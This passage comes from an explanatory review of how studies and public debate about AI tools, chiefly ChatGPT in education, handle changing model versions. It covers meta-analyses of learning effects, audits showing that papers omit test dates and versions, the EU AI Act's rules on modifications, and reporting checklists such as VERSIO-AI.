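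The true effects also varied a lot between studies, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.42. If they follow a bell curve around the average of 0.52, about one study in nine would have a true effect below zero. The 12 studies that randomly assigned individual students to groups, usually the most reliable design, had a lower average effect of 0.35.

A living review can correct its mistakes quickly. For the sixth version, Strohmaier and colleagues added five studies and removed two. They had misclassified the comparison group in one, and the other had used data from a different team's paper without acknowledgement. These changes lowered the average from 0.57 to 0.52. By contrast, Wang and Fan's figure stood for almost a year after other researchers challenged it.

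Although the review is updated frequently and is as current as the published research allows, it mostly describes models that students have stopped using. Only one of its 37 studies used technology from 2026, and 17 used technology from 2023 or earlier.

Broader reviews of the research are less encouraging. In *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, published on Code Acts in Education, Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh describes an analysis of almost 70 meta-analyses on AI and learning. That analysis found severe publication bias and concluded that the evidence could not support concrete recommendations for schools. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a review of AI in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that found an effect of only 0.076 after correcting for publication bias. Their own data on mathematics showed weak evidence against such bias, perhaps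 because they used stricter criteria for including studies.

Williamson expects technology companies to fill the gap. Google is running randomised trials of AI tutors in schools in Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and OpenAI has developed its own way to measure learning with study mode. These companies can know exactly which version each student used, which outside researchers often cannot find out, but they have a commercial interest in the results.

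### Cheating, dependence and wrong answers

People debating ChatGPT in public have paid even less attention to its versions than researchers have. For *ChatGPT in education*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected 247,484 tweets about ChatGPT and education from December 2022 to March 2023. They used software to find the negative tweets and group them by topic, then sorted the topics by hand. The main worries were cheating, the loss of skills, the limits of ChatGPT's abilities, school policies and jobs.

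GPT-4 came out during the study period, but it appears in the study mainly as an event that set off positive tweets. None of the tweets the researchers chose to represent the topics names a version. Worries rose in January when ChatGPT passed business and law exams, while one tweet reported that it had failed India's civil service exam. These results came from particular models, but people shared them as facts about ChatGPT. The data end 17 days after GPT-4's release, so they can't show whether people later began to distinguish between versions.

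Early school rules were just as general. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, and the University of Hong Kong temporarily banned ChatGPT and other AI tools from coursework. Two early bans are too few to show what schools' guidance contains today. One advantage of a general rule is that schools don't need to rewrite it after every update.

Some of these worries depend on the version much more than others.

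| Worry | What a new version can change | What it leaves the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | How often they occur, and in which subjects | Students may trust an answer they cannot check |
| Cheating | Which assignments the tool can complete | A student can hand in work that someone or something else did |
| Dependence | Whether the tool offers hints or full solutions | Students who skip practice may not develop the skill |
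| Unequal access | How far the paid model is ahead of the free one | Some students cannot afford to pay |

Wrong answers are the problem most directly tied to the version of ChatGPT. *Generative AI Takes a Statistics Exam* (2025) cites earlier research in which GPT-3.5 did poorly on the US bar exam and GPT-4 did very well. In mathematics, Strohmaier and colleagues point to a review published in February 2025 that discussed weaknesses later versions of ChatGPT had mostly overcome. Both warnings and reassurance about wrong answers can therefore go out of date, because an update can fix old mistakes or introduce new ones, as the June 2023 update to GPT-4 did with prime numbers.

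Students can become dependent on ChatGPT even when its answers are correct. A student who copies a correct solution misses the same practice as one who copies a wrong one, and may have less reason to stop and think. The programming studies fit this concern, because students who had used AI lost their advantage when they had to take the exam without it. The studies do not prove that these students had become dependent, since they did not do clearly worse than students who had learned without AI.

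Students could use ChatGPT to cheat from the start, because even the first version could write a passable essay. Updates can make cheating harder to prevent, since a teacher who sets problems that the current model can't solve may have to replace them when the next one is released. Computing reports that some education systems have brought back handwritten coursework. Students can still copy out an AI's answer by hand at home, but a supervised exam without devices works the same way whichever model is current.

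## How research and debate about AI and society handle changing systems

Researchers in education and other fields often leave out which version of an AI system they tested, and when. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), the largest audit so far, covers 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. Of the papers available in full, only 18.4% gave the date of the test. In an estimated 52.5% of abstracts, the conclusions were about AI in general rather than the models tested.

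### What the audits counted

Gringras and Salahshoor searched a public index of research for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read each title and abstract. They could check the full text of about a quarter of the papers for test dates, and 877 of these 4,757 papers (18%) reported one. The share was 28% in medicine and 5% in programming, with no clear trend over time.

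The 52.5% is an estimate because DeepSeek made mistakes. It labelled about 42% of abstracts as general. A comparison with papers that two people had labelled showed that it recognised about 75% of the general abstracts and wrongly included about 5% of the others. If p is the true share, then

0.42 = 0.75 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

which gives a p of about 53%. The researchers used a more elaborate version of this correction. Relying on only one of the two people's labels would have given 50.2% or 58.6%, so "about half" is as precise as the evidence allows. The habit seems to be growing. Among the papers labelled by hand, the share was 42% for 2022 to 2024 and 60% for 2025 and 2026.

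The audit also measured how far the tested models were behind the best ones available, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score:

gap = C_best(t) − C_tested

Here t is the date of the test, C_best(t) is the score of the best model available on that date, and C_tested is the score of the best model in the paper. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). But most papers gave no test date, so the researchers generally assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The research in those papers may have been unusually careful, so the figure for the rest is uncertain.

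Many people use free or cheap models, and a test of one of those may be more useful to them than a test of the best model on the market. A gap between the model a study tests and the best one available is therefore not necessarily a fault. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat their analysis with affordable models as the standard, but did not do so.

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, measured the age of the models in 1,845 publications that evaluated language models between January 2023 and November 2026. At publication, the newest model in each had a median age of 474 days. The yearly median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. Part of the early rise was unavoidable, because few chatbots were old enough in 2023 to be out of date. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's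 release.

Medicine shows a similar pattern. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 publications and found that the average age of the newest model named in each rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in mid-2026. Researchers were switching to newer models, but too slowly to keep up. If they had kept to the 2023 mix of model families, the average would have reached almost 33 months.

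The number of papers found to name the version they studied depends heavily on how much detail is required. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, set a strict standard and found that only one of 137 studies fully described the version tested. Their search ended in October 2023, so the result describes early research on ChatGPT. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, found a dated snapshot or something equally precise in seven of 40 recent publications. *ChatGPT and U(X)* (2025), a review of research on people's experience of ChatGPT, counted any stated version and found one in 37 of 58 reports. But 55 of the 58 did not say whether people had used the free or the paid product.

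| Audit | Publications | What counted | Share that qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | 137 studies of health advice, to October 2023 | A full description of the version | 0.7% |
| Iacono | 40 varied publications, July 2025 to July 2026 | A dated snapshot or equivalent | 17.5% |
| *ChatGPT and U(X)* | 58 reports on user experience | Any version | 64% |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Medical publications from 2026 that name a model | A version, access date, setting or similar detail | 73.5% |

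Iacono chose the 40 publications for variety, so the second row is not an estimate for the whole field. The best evidence of improvement comes from Bin Tareaf and colleagues, who applied one standard to every year and found a rise from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026. According to *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025), the share of software engineering papers that reported the settings used to generate answers also rose, from 31.2% in 2023 to 57.8% in 2025. *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) found that studies consistently named the model version but gave the date of the experiment much less often.

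### The figures for education

Education had the widest median gap, at 12.63 points, of the five fields Gringras and Salahshoor set out to compare. They also checked whether papers reported every setting that applied to their model, such as reasoning mode, tool access and prompt style. Across all fields, 36 of 3,052 papers did (1.2%). None of the 705 education papers did, though about eight would have at the overall rate.

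The gap of 12.63 points equals the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on the index. This fits with *Artificial Intelligence in Secondary Education* (2026), which cites several reviews that found education researchers mostly used GPT-3.5. But Gringras and Salahshoor counted "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 when no version was given, so part of the gap may reflect missing information rather than old models.

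### How a claim loses its version and date

Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical medical study whose result becomes more general with each retelling. The table traces a claim of this kind. Its score, date and policy document are also invented.

| Stage | What the reader learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test | GPT-4o mini, without reasoning, tools or web search, diagnosed 52% of cases correctly in March 2025 | Nothing |
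| Methods section | The researchers tested GPT-4o mini | The date, the snapshot and the settings |
| Abstract | Language models fail at clinical diagnosis | The model's name |
| Headline | AI fails at clinical diagnosis | The kind of AI |
| Policy document | Hospitals should not use AI for diagnosis | Any sign that the advice rests on one test |

A journalist can check the paper to find out which model failed, but can't find a date that the paper leaves out. Leaving out the date is therefore the hardest omission to repair, although it seems the least important at the time.

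Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often papers leave out details and generalise, but they did not trace any real claim through these stages or measure how often these practices lead to a misleading headline or policy. The retracted review of ChatGPT in education went through similar stages within one paper, from studies of several models to advice for governments.

Outdated claims can also be too favourable. Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions did, but found no clear difference.

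### Why researchers test old models and leave out details

Gringras and Salahshoor did not test any causes, so the evidence on causes comes from smaller or narrower studies. That evidence is stronger on why the models are old than on why papers leave out versions and dates.

Slow publication accounts for part of the age of the models in published studies. Among the 545 journal articles for which Gabashvili found submission dates, the newest model covered was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the article, and publication took a median of another 137 days. Faster peer review would therefore solve only part of the problem, because most of the ageing happened before submission. That earlier period includes planning, testing, writing and rejections by other journals, and the dates don't show how long each took.

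Randomised trials tested older models than other studies did, which Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute more to the choice of model than to the length of the research. Of the trials, 62% used a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than other studies. But a trial that began with GPT-3.5 when it was current, and took two years, would also count as having chosen a discontinued family. Only 22 trials tested a family still receiving updates, so the comparison does not rule out slow research as a cause.

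Cost and access may explain why researchers test weaker models, but there is little direct evidence for this. In 4,014 papers in the Gringras and Salahshoor audit, researchers tested a model when a better one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was available. In 2,588 of these papers, the tested model was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the better one was GPT-4. This fits the cost explanation, because ChatGPT users had to pay for GPT-4 at first. But some of these papers may have named only "ChatGPT", in which case nobody knows which model they tested.

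Providers cause some of the omissions. Floating names and unannounced updates can prevent even careful researchers from knowing which version answered. Developers may also be disclosing less. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the 2026 AI Index, which reports that the average score on a developer transparency index fell from 58 to 40. Researchers may be unable to report the snapshot because of this secrecy, but they always know the date they ran a test, so they have no excuse for omitting it.

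Model retirement can prevent others from repeating a study, but it does not explain why the study's report leaves out details. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. About 42% involved a model that its provider had retired before publication or would retire within two years after it. Only 2.9% involved a model that was already retired when the paper appeared, though for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the share was a third. The researchers could not measure unannounced updates to models that were still available, so they probably underestimated the problem.

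It is harder to study why researchers want general conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that researchers may believe one model represents the rest, follow the usual style of abstracts, or want attention. But they did not ask any researchers, and their count shows only that general claims are common, not why researchers make them.

### When an old result is still useful

A new model does not make an earlier result false, and Gabashvili points out that the new model may not even be better at the task. Iacono therefore distinguishes a model's age from a claim's currency, meaning how well the evidence still supports the claim after the technology has changed. For example, the claim that "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" will remain true, but the more general claim that "large language models achieve 68%" may become false with the next release.

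Some kinds of claim probably go out of date faster than others.

| Kind of claim | Example | How quickly Iacono expects it to age |
|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | AI cannot solve this kind of problem | Quickly, after a major new model |
| Behaviour of a product | The chatbot refuses these requests | Quickly, after a change to the model or the software around it |
| Pattern of errors | The model misses rare diseases | It varies, and the pattern may last even if the score improves |
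| Effects on people and institutions | Teachers change how they set assignments | Often more slowly |

Claims about what AI systems can do can become outdated very quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and that GPT-5 solved 74.9%. The two tests used different set-ups, which may explain part of the difference, but a claim that AI fails at most of these problems would have needed revising within about a year.

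The argument that effects on people outlast a model version is reasonable but incomplete. Cheating raises the same question of honesty whichever model a student uses, but learning and emotional attachment can depend on the version, as the protests over GPT-4o showed for attachment. Iacono presents the categories as a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether different readers would put the same claims in the same categories or whether claims go out of date at the predicted rates.

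### A dispute over an average for "GPT-4"

An exchange of letters in October 2026 concerned a review of language models in mental health care. The review had combined four studies of GPT-4 into one average and four of GPT-3.5 into another. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) objected that each average might mix several substantially different models, so the "GPT-4" average might not match any system a clinician could use. As evidence that snapshots differ, Zhang cited the fall in GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers from 84% to 51%, which mostly reflected a change in the answer it usually gave.

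Zhang asked for the review to report the version and test date for each study, check whether studies without a version affected the result, and state that it had not formally tested the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The abstract had reported that GPT-4 had higher sensitivity, meaning it correctly identified a larger share of the people with a condition.

Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors’ Reply*, agreed that the name GPT-4 can cover models that behave differently, but corrected Zhang's claim that the review did not collect test dates. The review's appendix had a field for the date of every study and listed exact snapshots for several. Where the original study gave no date, the reviewers recorded it as missing. They also accepted that their results did not show GPT-4 to be better than GPT-3.5. They did not act on the request for an additional check, which could have shown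 little with only four studies in each group.

Their main defence was that medical reviews rarely combine identical treatments. They argued that the average describes several closely related models and that readers should not treat it as the performance of one stable system. The results varied widely between studies, but the patients, tasks, prompts and definitions of success also varied, so nobody could tell how much of the variation in results came from the model version.

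The comparison with medicine is only partly fair. An average over drug trials that used different doses can still be informative, and a doctor can usually go on prescribing any of those doses, but a provider can withdraw a model altogether. According to Wolfrath and colleagues, OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4 for retirement on 23 October 2026, eight days after the letters appeared. An average over old versions helps a clinician only if the next version resembles them, and the average is not evidence that it will.

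Zhang also suggested a partial remedy for when a study doesn't state the model version, which is to use its publication date to rule out later models. A study published in September 2023, for example, cannot have used a snapshot from that November. However, the date cannot identify which of the earlier models the researchers tested.

### Change in public debate

Nobody seems to have measured how often news reports, policy documents or political speeches leave out the version and date of an AI test. The audits cover research papers, and the study of tweets about ChatGPT in education was not designed to count mentions of versions. The claim that public debate usually ignores changes in AI systems is therefore plausible but unproven. A researcher could test it by sampling news articles about AI studies and checking which details from each study they include.

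Some public reports on AI risk address change. In October 2025, the International AI Safety Report, written by experts for governments, began to publish shorter updates between its annual editions because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. Gringras and Salahshoor say the UK AI Security Institute's work on trends treats each benchmark result as a snapshot in time. But these reports mainly follow progress from one model to the next, so a reader could still assume that each model behaves the same way while it is on sale.

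The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, addresses changes to a system more directly. It sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used to decide on admissions, mark students' work or detect cheating in exams. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess whether it meets the requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This means a change to the system's intended purpose, or a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements.

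Suppose a company sells essay-marking software and later replaces its language model. If the replacement was unplanned and the new model marks some groups of students unfairly, the change could count as a substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning after its sale do not count if the provider specified and assessed them in advance. The FDA's plans for medical devices use a similar idea. Another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties.

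The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime. The rule on modifications applies only when someone changes the system, but an unchanged marking system could become less accurate if students began to write differently, and only monitoring would reveal it. Providers must also have a written agreement with suppliers of components, including AI models, that covers the information and technical access the provider needs. This could help with unannounced updates, but it does not oblige a supplier to keep a model unchanged.

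These high-risk rules do not normally cover a student who asks ChatGPT for help with homework. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start for most high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. The original dates may no longer apply if that proposal has been adopted.

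### What reporting checklists can fix

Several groups have written checklists for studies of language models. Under TRIPOD-LLM, a medical guideline that both sides in the mental health dispute recommend, researchers should report the model's name, version and snapshot date. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires the version, the date of the study and any settings the researchers chose. Companies may not reveal everything about products such as ChatGPT, so under the same guidelines researchers should report what they can and acknowledge what they cannot.

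Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits any of three items: the exact model version, whether its claims concern the best models or a particular class of model, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences. The three items don't include the date, even though most papers omit it and it may be the only clue to which version a floating model name referred to at the time. A separate specification for the checklist bases rejection on the version and the date instead. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two rules.

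A checklist does little if journals do not enforce it. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for clinical trials of AI, already asked trials to report the algorithm's version, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only 29 of 58 randomised trials gave enough detail to identify the system. Studies comparing models, which are usually weaker medical evidence, did so in 83% of cases. Bin Tareaf and colleagues believe that enforcement at submission would be enough. This would be easy to try, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

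An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, so naming the version is not enough to make a result repeatable. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends running each task several times and reporting how much the results vary. A later attempt counts as a successful replication if its result falls within limits set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average. If the original runs averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a new result of 78% would qualify and one of 70% would not. The failed replication would give researchers a reason to investigate, but would not by itself show whether the model, the servers or the test had changed.

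Iacono goes further and asks researchers to update important claims. When a journal accepted a paper, its authors would list relevant new models and explain which conclusions those models might affect. If a central claim was likely to have changed, they would rerun a small set of cases chosen in advance and publish the result as a dated addition, leaving the original analysis intact. Iacono's audit of 40 publications found only three whose authors had clearly rerun their tests on a newer model.

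Rerunning a test on a small sample takes few resources but gives an imprecise score. With 50 randomly chosen questions and a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone could move the score by about 13 percentage points in either direction. Such a test could show that a new model had overcome a serious weakness, but it would miss most of the smaller changes that matter when two models are close. Choosing the most difficult or dangerous cases makes the test more relevant, but the score then no longer estimates performance on the whole task.

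Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028. They point out that if reporting has improved by then, it would take a separate study to find out whether checklists caused the improvement.
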